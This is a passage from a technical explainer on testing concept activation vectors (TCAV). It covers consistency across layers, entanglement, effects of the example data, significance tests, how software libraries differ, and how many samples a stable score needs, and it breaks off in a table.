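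TCAV scores for the same concept and class can disagree between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the probes were over 93% accurate at both. The consistency score measures this disagreement as $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the fraction of layers where a concept's TCAV score is above the average for CAVs fitted to random pictures. It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. The consistency score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet50, but 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet50 scored 0.5 or less. For eight layers, that means a split of six to two or closer.

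Some of this disagreement comes from the fitting method. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared TCAV scores at layers near the end of several networks with those at the second-to-last layer, defining agreement as one minus the difference between the scores. In a text classifier, agreement was 1.00 at all five layers with pattern-CAVs and between 0.44 and 0.70 with SVMs. For image networks it was mostly above 0.75 with pattern-CAVs, except on ImageNet, where pattern-CAVs reached 0.66 and SVMs 0.93 at one late layer of ResNet50. Agreement between layers doesn't show that a direction stands for the intended concept, since a road direction labelled "car" could produce the same misleading score at every layer.

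Entanglement means that a CAV for one concept also represents another. Computing the cosine similarity between CAVs for different concepts can reveal this, if some pairs are more similar than they should be. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When colours and shapes combined freely, the "red" and "triangle" CAVs showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, they showed a small positive association. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated fits of a single concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative similarities, so the "red" CAV also represented "not green" and "not blue".

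In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network was unlikely to be using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This accuracy doesn't quite rule out the use of red, because red guaranteed a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. But the example pictures for "red" contained only triangles, which is enough to explain the high score even if the network ignored colour.

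For position, the check is to compute the length of the CAV's weights at each place in the layer's grid,

$$n_p = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c v_{c,p}^2}.$$

Positions where $n_p$ is near zero contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the large values of $n_p$ were also on the left. In a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", the "stripes on the left" CAV had a high TCAV score, while the score of the "stripes on the right" CAV often didn't differ from random. An analyst whose examples show the concept mostly on one side could therefore miss a concept that the network uses. For ordinary "striped" examples, $n_p$ was uneven in a different way for each CAV, but its average over 30 CAVs was uniform.

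Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting $n_p$. They don't advise abandoning CAVs, and a CAV deliberately tied to one position is useful for testing whether a network treats the left and right of a picture differently.

### Changing the dataset

CAVs for the same concept can differ when they are fitted on different collections of example pictures. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well within each collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.02. The collections differ considerably in content (dogs appear in 12% of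 Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's), and the paper recommends using examples that resemble the network's training data. Noise in the fit could also account for some of the difference. Comparing CAVs fitted on two halves of one collection gives a baseline for how much.

Changing only the negative pictures can change what a CAV stands for. Nicolson and colleagues trained ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks, with 70 pictures each. The probes were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random skin pictures, and 60–75% accurate when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But with the expert-labelled negatives, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often became each other's nearest neighbours, probably because they shared a negative set. The TCAV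 scores had looked convincing, since many were consistent across layers and irregular features scored high in malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless rejected both sets of CAVs as uninterpretable. This seems right, and it means that plausible TCAV scores are weak evidence that a CAV stands for the intended concept.

Correlations in the analyst's pictures can produce a high score even for a concept that was absent from the network's training data. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope artefact, then audited it on pictures where the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's importance score for the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes, and the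 CAV-based scores were also high. Their alternative, ICON, divides a layer's variance among the class and all the labelled concepts, and gives any shared part to the strongest contributor. It assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers. However, ICON can only correct for concepts that someone has labelled, and its convention of giving the shared part to the strongest contributor could hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

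### Looking at what matches the CAV

Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by eye in two ways. One was to take pictures that had not been used to fit the CAV and sort them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted striped pictures by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three all showed women. The other was activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the match with the CAV. The resulting patterns for "corgi" and "knitted texture" resembled those concepts.

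Sorting pictures by a CAV to check its meaning can invite confirmation bias, because a viewer who knows the label looks for it. Pictures of pinstripes seem to fit a "CEO" CAV, but a CAV for suits would rank them first too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers have to work out the meaning of directions that an algorithm discovers without labels, but rarely give the same scrutiny to a CAV that comes with a label. The bias is worse if a car CAV is checked by sorting only pictures of cars, since the top ones will show cars whatever the CAV represents. Sorting pictures that don't contain the concept, or asking someone who doesn't know the label to guess it, is more informative.

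Maps of the contributions $\phi_p$ can reveal things that sorting does not. For "building", the maps often highlighted the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Maps for pooled CAVs highlighted these corners much less.

A check that relies less on visual judgment is to predict TCAV scores for classes where the answer is obvious, then compute them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed the score for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and got about 70% for the dog breeds and near 50% for most others. But at several late layers the breeds didn't stand out, even though probes usually separate concepts most accurately in late layers. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason for choosing a layer.

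### A sequence of checks

The following order puts cheap checks first.

1. Measure held-out accuracy. If it is near 50%, the layer may not represent the concept linearly, or the examples may be too few or too mixed. Try another layer and better examples before computing any TCAV score.
2. Refit the CAV on separate halves of the examples. A low cosine similarity between the two means that sampling noise largely determines the direction, and more examples are the remedy.
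3. Look at the highest-scoring pictures that lack the concept. If they share a background or a companion object, the CAV partly represents that. Add such pictures to the negative set and refit.
4. Test on pictures that show the concept without its usual company, with replaced backgrounds if necessary. If accuracy collapses here but not in step 1, a TCAV score could belong to the background as easily as to the concept.
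5. Compare the CAV with those of related concepts. An unexpected similarity may come from a shared negative set, which is easy to change, or from concepts that occur together in the examples. If no available pictures separate two concepts, the analyst can only report on the pair.
6. Plot the CAV's weights by position. If they are lopsided for a concept that can appear anywhere, flip the example pictures at random or pool over positions.
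7. Repeat the analysis with examples from another source and at several layers. If the TCAV score changes sides between sources, the finding holds at most for one kind of picture. If it changes sides between layers, there is no single answer for the network, and the analyst should report each layer separately.

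## Computing the TCAV score and testing its significance

Once a CAV has passed these checks, computing a TCAV score takes one gradient and one dot product per input. Interpreting the score is harder because the value that indicates "no influence" can vary.

### Concept sensitivity

Split the network at the layer where the analyst fitted the CAV. The earlier part turns an input into an activation $h$, and the later part turns $h$ into the logit $z(h)$. Concept sensitivity $S$ is the change in the logit per unit of distance when the activation moves a very short way along the CAV $v$:

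$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{z(h + \varepsilon v) - z(h)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A step of length $\varepsilon$ changes the $i$-th number in the activation by $\varepsilon v_i$. That alters the logit by about $\varepsilon v_i$ times the rate $\partial z / \partial h_i$, and for short steps the separate effects add up:

$$z(h + \varepsilon v) \approx z(h) + \varepsilon \sum_i v_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i}.$$

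The error shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. Subtracting $z(h)$, dividing by $\varepsilon$ and taking the limit therefore gives the dot product used in the earlier sections:

$$S = \nabla z(h) \cdot v.$$

The gradient doesn't depend on the CAV, so testing 20 concepts at a layer takes no more gradients than testing one.

### From sensitivities to a score

With $X_k$ for the inputs labelled with class $k$, the TCAV score is

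$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Take a layer with two numbers, a "striped" CAV $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and five zebra photographs.

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | no |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 | yes |
| (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. The mean sensitivity is 1.7/5 = 0.34.

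The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so the fourth photograph counts as much as the second, although its sensitivity is an eighth as large. If the third sensitivity were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.8, but the mean sensitivity would fall to −3.62. Ignoring magnitude makes the score robust to a single extreme input, but it can also hide a strong effect on a minority of inputs. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead use a measure that includes magnitude.

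Captum reports such a measure next to the sign-based score, but its documentation and code define it differently. The documentation defines "magnitude" as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, which would be 1.9/2.1 = 0.90 here. The code computes the plain mean, 0.34. It also doesn't scale the classifier's weights to length one at this step, so with weights of (3, 4), which point the same way as (0.6, 0.8), the result would be 1.7. In Captum's zebra tutorial, replacing one random set with another changed the magnitude at one layer from 2.20 to 1.08, while the sign-based score was 1 both times. Some of that drop may come only from a change in the length of the weights.

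The pattern-CAV is the only vector whose length is meaningful before scaling. If the unscaled pattern-CAV is (3, 4), then 1.7 is the estimated average rise in the zebra logit when this whole difference vector is added to each photograph's activation. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the full step. An analyst can check the estimate by adding the vector and running the rest of the network.

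### Testing the score against 0.5

Refitting the CAV against many random batches, typically 500, gives Kim and colleagues a TCAV score for each batch. The average of these scores is the multi-run TCAV score. With $s$ runs, an average of $\bar T$ and a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the statistic for a t-test against 0.5 is

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{s}}.$$

The test is two-sided, so a score well below 0.5 can also be significant. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. For example, ten runs with an average score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15 give $t = 2.53$ and a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.025.

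At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras with some CAVs, and the test removed this result as spurious. Li ran a smaller version of the test on another classifier, using ten random sets of 50 pictures, and "dotted" was again not significant for zebras at the 0.05 level. Li skipped the Bonferroni correction because there were few random sets, but recommends it in practice.

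A broad search needs a stricter correction than dividing the significance threshold by two. An analyst who tries 20 concepts at four layers runs 80 tests. If none of the concepts had any influence and the test worked as intended, an average of two tests would pass at the 0.025 threshold. The Bonferroni threshold for 80 tests is 0.05/80, or about 0.0006.

The null hypothesis is that the average score over all the random batches the analyst could have drawn is 0.5. The concept pictures, the zebra photographs and the network stay fixed. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore means that the result doesn't come from an unlucky random batch, but a different set of 30 stripe pictures could still give a different answer. Refitting 500 times with the same 30 pictures can't show whether it would. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the network ignores the concept, since a concept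 that strongly raises the logit for half the zebras and strongly lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5.

### Testing against random CAVs

Many analysts compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs that represent nothing in particular. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs for the concept, each with a different random set, and then fit random CAVs that separate one random set from another. They compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances:

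$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_R}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_C^2/s_C + \hat\sigma_R^2/s_R}}.$$

The subscript $C$ stands for the concept and $R$ for random. In this test, a concept counts as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the concept's CAVs have the same average score as CAVs fitted to two random sets, whatever that average is.

Nicolson and colleagues report that the random average is often very close to 0.5, in which case the two tests should mostly agree. The average is close to 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and so the sign of every sensitivity. Both orders are equally likely, so the expected score is 0.5 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. If a fraction $q$ of them are zero for every CAV, the expected score is $(1-q)/2$. With $q = 0.4$, random CAVs average 0.3. A concept that also scores 0.3 would look significantly negative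 in the test against 0.5, even though its score matches the random average.

The comparison with random CAVs is therefore safer, but it needs enough separate random sets. Ten sets make 45 pairs, but each set appears in nine of them, so a t-test that treats the 45 scores as independent will overstate the evidence.

Neither test checks whether a CAV represents the intended concept, so a "striped" CAV that partly represents close-ups of fabric can pass both even if the network doesn't use stripes. Comparing "striped" with other textures from the same collection is a better test of whether the stripes matter.

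### Linear heads, zeros and small effects

Suppose everything after the chosen layer is linear, so that $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity, $w \cdot v$. The TCAV score of a single CAV is therefore 1 if $w \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise, whether it is computed from one zebra photograph or a thousand.

This happens in ordinary networks. In the one that Nicolson and colleagues trained on Elements, the output of the last convolutional layer goes through average pooling and one fully connected layer, both of which are linear. ResNet50 ends the same way. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), recommends the layer closest to the prediction, where a linear head is most likely to follow.

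With a linear head, a multi-run score of 0.9 means that 90% of the CAVs had a positive $w \cdot v$. It doesn't measure how many zebras the concept affects. If all 500 runs give a score of 1, the standard deviation is zero and the t-statistic is undefined. It makes more sense to report the values of $w \cdot v$ and their spread across runs, or to use an earlier layer.

Zero sensitivities can also cause the score to be misread. The score counts only positive values, so a concept the logit doesn't depend on can score 0. In the earlier example with $z = 2a_1 - a_2 + 0a_3$, the third feature scores 0 because its sensitivity is zero for every input. The second feature also scores 0, but because increasing it always lowers the logit. Schnoor and colleagues point out this ambiguity, and their smoothed version of the score counts a zero sensitivity as one half.

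A simple check is to compute the score for $-v$ as well. The two scores add up to one minus the share of zeros, so the second feature gives 0 and 1, and the third gives 0 and 0. For a concept and a random set, Captum's example classifier already returns weights for both directions, and this is the only case where the second number is useful. Exact zeros are less common for estimated CAVs than in this toy example, because a small error in the direction usually produces a tiny positive or negative value, which the score counts the same as a large one.

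A significant result also doesn't mean a large effect. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, an average score of 0.52 gives $t = 2.98$ and a p-value of about 0.003. Even a score of 1 may come from sensitivities of 0.001 on every input. The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so it measures how consistent the direction of the influence is, not its size. LIT's tutorial is therefore wrong to say that a longer bar, meaning a score further from the random reference, shows a greater influence. The mean sensitivity should accompany the score, preferably in units of the whole concept difference. If adding that difference raises the zebra logit by 0.01, and the zebra logit leads the next class by 5, the concept has little effect on the answer.

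### Logits and probabilities

A rise in the zebra logit doesn't always make "zebra" more likely, because the other logits may rise faster. The probability of class $k$ is $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Taking its logarithm and differentiating along the CAV gives

$$\nabla \log p_k \cdot v = S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the sensitivity of the logit for class $j$. Suppose a photograph has a probability of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.4 for "tiger", and stripes have a sensitivity of 1 for the zebra logit and 3 for the tiger logit. The result is 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = −0.8. Stripes raise the zebra logit and make the answer "zebra" less likely.

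The definition in Kim and colleagues' paper uses the logit, but their official code differentiates the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_k$, according to the documentation of *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a function in another library, PyTorch Concepts. A forum post, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes the relevant lines of the code, which count an input as positive if the dot product of the loss gradient with the CAV is below zero. In the example, the paper's formula would count the photograph as positive, but the code would not.

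The probability is a better choice than the logit for testing whether a concept favours one class over the others, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the logit sensitivity but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The choice also affects the linear-head problem. With three or more classes, the sign of the derivative of $\log p_k$ can vary between inputs even if the head is linear, because the probabilities vary. With two classes it can't, because the derivative is the other class's probability times the difference between $S_k$ and the other class's sensitivity, a difference that is constant for a linear head.

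### Regression and language models

TCAV needs only a number to differentiate and a set of inputs, so it also works for regression, where the predicted value takes the place of the logit. For a network that estimates house prices from photographs, a TCAV score of 0.8 for "garden" means that a small step towards "garden" would raise the estimate for 80% of the houses tested. Regression has no classes, so the analyst has to choose which houses to test, and cheap and expensive houses may give different scores. With the unscaled pattern-CAV, the mean sensitivity is an amount of money, which makes it easier to interpret than in classification.

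TCAV works in much the same way on text classifiers, once the analyst has chosen an activation to represent the text. LIT's tutorial tests BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, using the activation at a special token that summarises the sentence. The concept "acting", defined by 28 sentences containing "acting", "actor" or "actress", scored about 0.91 for positive sentiment. The score for "music" didn't differ significantly from those for random sets of sentences. To test for an effect of gender, the tutorial replaces "actor" with "actress" in the same sentences and fits a relative CAV between the two versions. The result also wasn't significant. Swapping a word is a good way to choose examples because the two sets differ only in that word.

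Captum's tutorial *TCAV NLP* tests the concept "positive adjectives" on a small network with a single output for sentiment. Each concept example is seven tokens long, so that its activations have the same shape as those of the test sentences, and consists mostly of full stops with a word such as "fantastic" in varying positions. The tutorial contrasts these examples with five sets of random lines of poetry. "Positive adjectives" scored high for three positive sentences and low for three negative ones, and the tutorial presents both results as expected. But it differentiates the same output for both groups. If that output measures positive sentiment, the low score surprisingly means that moving towards positive adjectives would make the negative sentences more negative. Each score is also based on only three sentences, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

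A model that generates text has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position. For an answer of one word, the analyst can differentiate the logit of "yes" minus that of "no", which removes anything that raises both equally. For a longer answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a natural choice is the log-probability of the whole answer,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

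For a language model, a set of prompts takes the place of the class, and the analyst also chooses the token positions at which to add the CAV to the activations. If the analyst adds it at several positions, the total sensitivity is the sum of the sensitivities at those positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, a later activation can't affect the prediction of an earlier token. The gradient of that prediction with respect to the later activation is exactly zero, so an analyst who adds the CAV only at a position after the prediction gets a TCAV score of 0 for every concept.

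### What existing software computes

The libraries vary in which quantity they differentiate and how much of the significance test they implement. Xplique, for example, takes a precomputed CAV and returns the share of inputs for which the logit's derivative along that CAV is positive. The function's documentation doesn't describe a significance test.

| Software | Differentiates | Returns | Significance test |
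|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Any chosen output | Share of positive sensitivities, and their mean | In the tutorials only |
| PyTorch Concepts | Any chosen output | Share of positive sensitivities | In a separate example, against CAVs fitted to random labels |
| Xplique | Class logit | Share of positive sensitivities | None described |
| LIT | Prediction of a chosen class | Score, with a reference from random sets | Built in |

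Captum can replace the gradient with other attribution methods. Its zebra tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between a baseline and the input. This can detect effects that have levelled off. For the earlier term $\min(a_3, 4)$ with $a_3 = 5$, the gradient is 0 at the input but 1 over the first four fifths of the way from 0 to 5, so the average is 0.8. The results are no longer the concept sensitivities that Kim and colleagues defined, so an analyst should say which method produced them.

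Both Captum tutorials also contain a mistake in the significance test. They compare the concept's scores with those of the random sets, but take both from the same classifiers. In the zebra tutorial, "striped" scores 1.00 and 0.98 against two random sets, and the random sets score 0.00 and 0.02. These are just the scores for the reversed CAVs. The test therefore compares each score $T$ with $1 - T$, and its statistic works out as

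$$t = \frac{\bar T - (1 - \bar T)}{\hat\sigma \sqrt{2/s}} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{s}}.$$

This statistic is 1.41 times the one from the test against 0.5. The test also assumes twice as many independent scores as there are. For the ten runs with an average of 0.62, the p-value falls from about 0.03 to about 0.002 without any new evidence. Comparing a concept with random CAVs requires a second group of scores from classifiers trained on pairs of random sets. The zebra tutorial trains some of these classifiers, but it tests their scores separately and never compares them with the scores for "striped".

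## How many samples a stable score needs

Two people who run TCAV on the same network with the same concept can get opposite answers. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs and tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class. At the last convolutional block of Inception-v3, an image classifier, 30 SVM filter-CAVs gave an average TCAV score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Everything after this block is linear, so each run could only score 0 or 1, and the average implies that 16 runs scored 1 and 14 scored 0. The SVMs were more than 75% accurate.

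Each run fitted the CAV to a different sample of example pictures but used the same network and test photographs. A slightly different CAV gives slightly different sensitivities, and a slight change can reverse the sign of a sensitivity that is close to zero.

How much a score varies between runs depends heavily on the fitting method. The pattern-CAV scored 1 in all 30 runs at the same block. The SVM also scored 1 in all 30 runs one step later, after the network had averaged the activations over image positions, which leaves far fewer numbers to fit. Aslam and colleagues found that the pattern-CAV's scores varied less between runs than the SVM's in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset.

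### How the noise shrinks

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept examples fixed and ask what happens as the number of random examples, $N$, grows. They measure a CAV's variance by adding up the variances of its entries. For the pattern-CAV, the result takes one line. The mean activation with the concept, $\bar h_+$, is fixed, so all the noise comes from the mean of the random examples, $\bar h_-$. If $\Sigma_-$ is the covariance matrix of the activations of single random examples, then

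$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-) = \frac{\Sigma_-}{N}.$$

Ten times as many random examples therefore give a tenth of the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as $1/N$ for logistic regression and the SVM when $N$ is large, under some technical conditions and if the software finds the exact minimum. The variance of concept sensitivity falls at the same rate because concept sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient $g$. For the pattern-CAV, this variance is $g^\top \Sigma_-\, g / N$.

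They tested this on four kinds of data:

- photographs, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted"
- tables of personal data, with "male" and "female" as concepts in a network that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000
- film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives
- models that combine images and text, with the same visual concepts as for photographs

In each setting they raised $N$ from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at every value, and repeated the procedure ten times. They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the variances. The table below gives the change in variance from $N = 10$ to $N = 300$ on the fitted curves for one layer of ResNet50. If variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by 97%.

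| Method | Fall in the CAV's variance | Fall in the TCAV score's variance | Standard deviation of the TCAV score at $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV | 95% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 72% | 0.04 |
| SVM | 37% | 34% | 0.06 |

The pattern-CAV follows the law closely, but the SVM does not, probably in part because stochastic gradient descent can stop before reaching the exact minimum. The layer, the scaling of the activations and the regularization strength also affect the variance at a given $N$, so a sample size that is enough for one network may be too small for another.

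More random examples can't remove the noise from the concept examples. If the analyst also counts the concept pictures as a random sample, the covariance of the pattern-CAV is

$$\Sigma_v = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

as Schnoor and colleagues show, where $\Sigma_+$ is the covariance matrix of the concept examples' activations and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two sets. Suppose that both kinds of picture vary equally, and take the variance from a single picture as the unit. With 50 of each, the variance is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Raising the random set to 500 brings it down to 0.022, and even an unlimited supply of random pictures leaves 0.02. Collecting 50 more concept pictures would achieve about as much as collecting 4,950 more random ones only if the random set grew too, since 100 and 50 give 0.03, while 100 of each give 0.02. Once the random set is several times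 larger than the concept set, new concept pictures are the better investment.

### Why the TCAV score can remain unstable

The TCAV score depends on the signs of the sensitivities, and signs settle more slowly than the sensitivities themselves. Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model for a single input. Its estimated sensitivity $S$ follows a normal distribution around the true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma$ is the noise contributed by one example and $N$ now counts all the examples used for the CAV. The probability that the estimate is positive is

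$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $x = 0$.

If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative for every $N$. The input counts as 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so the variance of this value stays at 0.25, the maximum for any quantity between 0 and 1. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs on or near this boundary "borderline points" and use them to explain why, in most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the CAV's variance fell. Averaging over more zebra photographs doesn't remove this variance, because the photographs all share one CAV and many of their signs flip together.

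This explanation is sound, but it may make the problem seem more permanent than it usually is. The sign eventually settles for any nonzero $\mu$. An input with $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$ needs about 1,600 examples before its sign is right 98% of the time, and one with $\mu/\sigma = 0.01$ needs about 40,000. At $N = 300$, the second input still has the wrong sign 43% of the time. An experiment that stops at 300 examples therefore can't show whether the variance has stopped falling or is still falling slowly.

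Some of the levelling off also seems to come from the classifiers. At one layer of a sentiment classifier, the standard deviation of the TCAV score at $N = 300$ was about 0.19 with the SVM, 0.15 with logistic regression and 0.04 with the pattern-CAV, whose fitted curve had practically no floor. Borderline inputs can't fully explain the levelling off there, because changing the fitting method removed most of it. For an analyst with unstable scores, trying the pattern-CAV is a better first step than adding more runs.

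### Averaging over runs

Multi-run TCAV reduces the variance whatever its cause. If $s$ runs are independent and each score has variance $V$, their average has variance $V/s$. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs, the variance of the average fell as the number of runs rose, even though each run had fewer pictures.

Since $V$ can't exceed 0.25, the standard error of the average is at most $0.5/\sqrt{s}$. This bound is 0.16 for ten runs, 0.09 for 30, 0.05 for 100 and 0.02 for the usual 500. The actual error is often much smaller, so it makes sense to start with ten or twenty runs, estimate $V$ from them, and add runs until $\sqrt{V/s}$ is small enough for the comparison. Distinguishing two concepts with scores of 0.70 and 0.75 takes far more runs than distinguishing two with scores of 0.2 and 0.9.

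The formula assumes that each run has its own random pictures. If the analyst repeatedly samples from the same pool of 1,000, the average settles on the score for that pool, and a different pool could give a slightly different score.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the pattern-CAV with as many random examples as the budget allows when the goal is a stable direction, for example to steer a model or remove a bias. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the results. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs within a fixed budget made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

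### One CAV and a smooth score

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the second recommendation. They would use the whole budget for one CAV and change the score instead. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces each input's contribution of 0 or 1 with a number in between, which is near 0.5 when the sensitivity is small compared with its noise.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient for input $i$, $S_i$ its concept sensitivity, and $\Sigma_v$ the covariance matrix of the CAV. The standard deviation of the sensitivity is $\tau_i$, where

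$$\tau_i^2 = g_i^\top \Sigma_v\, g_i,$$

and the score for a class with $m$ inputs is

$$\text{α-TCAV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ gives ordinary TCAV, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives 0.5 for everything.

The matrix $\Sigma_v$ looks unmanageable for a layer with 100,000 numbers, but with a pattern-CAV the analyst never has to compute it. Take the dot product of $g_i$ with the activation of every example picture. Before scaling the CAV to length one, $S_i$ is the mean of these dot products over the concept examples minus their mean over the random ones, and

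$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\text{variance over concept examples}}{n_+} + \frac{\text{variance over random examples}}{n_-}.$$

The ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is the Welch's t-test statistic for the two sets of dot products. Suppose there are 100 striped and 100 random pictures. For one zebra photograph, the dot products average 0.30 for the striped pictures and 0.10 for the random ones, with variances of 4 and 5. Then $S_i = 0.20$, $\tau_i = \sqrt{0.04 + 0.05} = 0.30$, and the vote with $\kappa = 1$ is $\Phi(0.67) = 0.75$. Another photograph with the same $S_i$ but a $\tau_i$ of 0.05 gets a vote of $\Phi(4)$, which is almost 1. Ordinary TCAV would count both photographs as 1.

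The example also shows why each input needs its own $\tau_i$. The spread of sensitivities across the class mixes the noise in the CAV with real differences between zebras, so it would be a poor substitute.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, which they call calibrated, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal noise and no prior opinion about the sensitivity.

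With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score equals that of multi-run TCAV with $s$ runs. If the analyst splits the examples into $s$ equal batches and fits a CAV to each, every batch has $1/s$ of the examples, so its CAV has covariance $s\,\Sigma_v$. The average of the batch CAVs is the CAV for the full set, which has covariance $\Sigma_v$. The remaining $(s-1)\,\Sigma_v$ is the covariance of the batch CAVs around that average. A batch therefore gives input $i$ a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi\bigl(S_i/(\sqrt{s-1}\,\tau_i)\bigr)$, which equals the smooth vote.

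The formula in effect computes the average that multi-run TCAV estimates from a few splits. Under the model, its variance is never larger than that of multi-run TCAV, even for a whole class of inputs that share one CAV. For an input with no true sensitivity, the variance is a third smaller with two runs and 36% smaller with very many.

### Dividing a budget of 400 examples

Suppose an input has $\mu/\sigma = 0.05$, and an analyst can train either one CAV on 400 examples or five CAVs on 80 examples each. With 400 examples, the true sensitivity is $\sqrt{400} \times 0.05 = 1$ standard deviation above zero, so the probability of a positive sign is $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. With 80, it is 0.45 standard deviations above zero, and the probability for each CAV falls to 0.67.

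| Score | Expected value | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one run with 400 examples | 0.84 | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five runs with 80 examples | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.151 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.027 | 0.134 |
| Calibrated α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.113 |

The last column is the average squared distance from 1, the score the input would get without noise. Multi-run TCAV has a third of the variance of a single run, but its error is nearly as large because its expected value is further from 1. The calibrated score has the smallest error of the four, but the best $\kappa$ depends on the input. If the true sensitivity were zero, the right score would be 0.5, and a smaller $\kappa$ would give a smaller error.

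For a layer followed by a linear head, the table applies to the whole class, because every input has the same sensitivity. At earlier layers, the class score averages over inputs with different values of $\mu/\sigma$.

Splitting the 400 examples more finely makes the shift towards 0.5 worse:

| Runs | Examples per run | Expected score | Standard deviation of the average | Distance from 0.5, in standard deviations |
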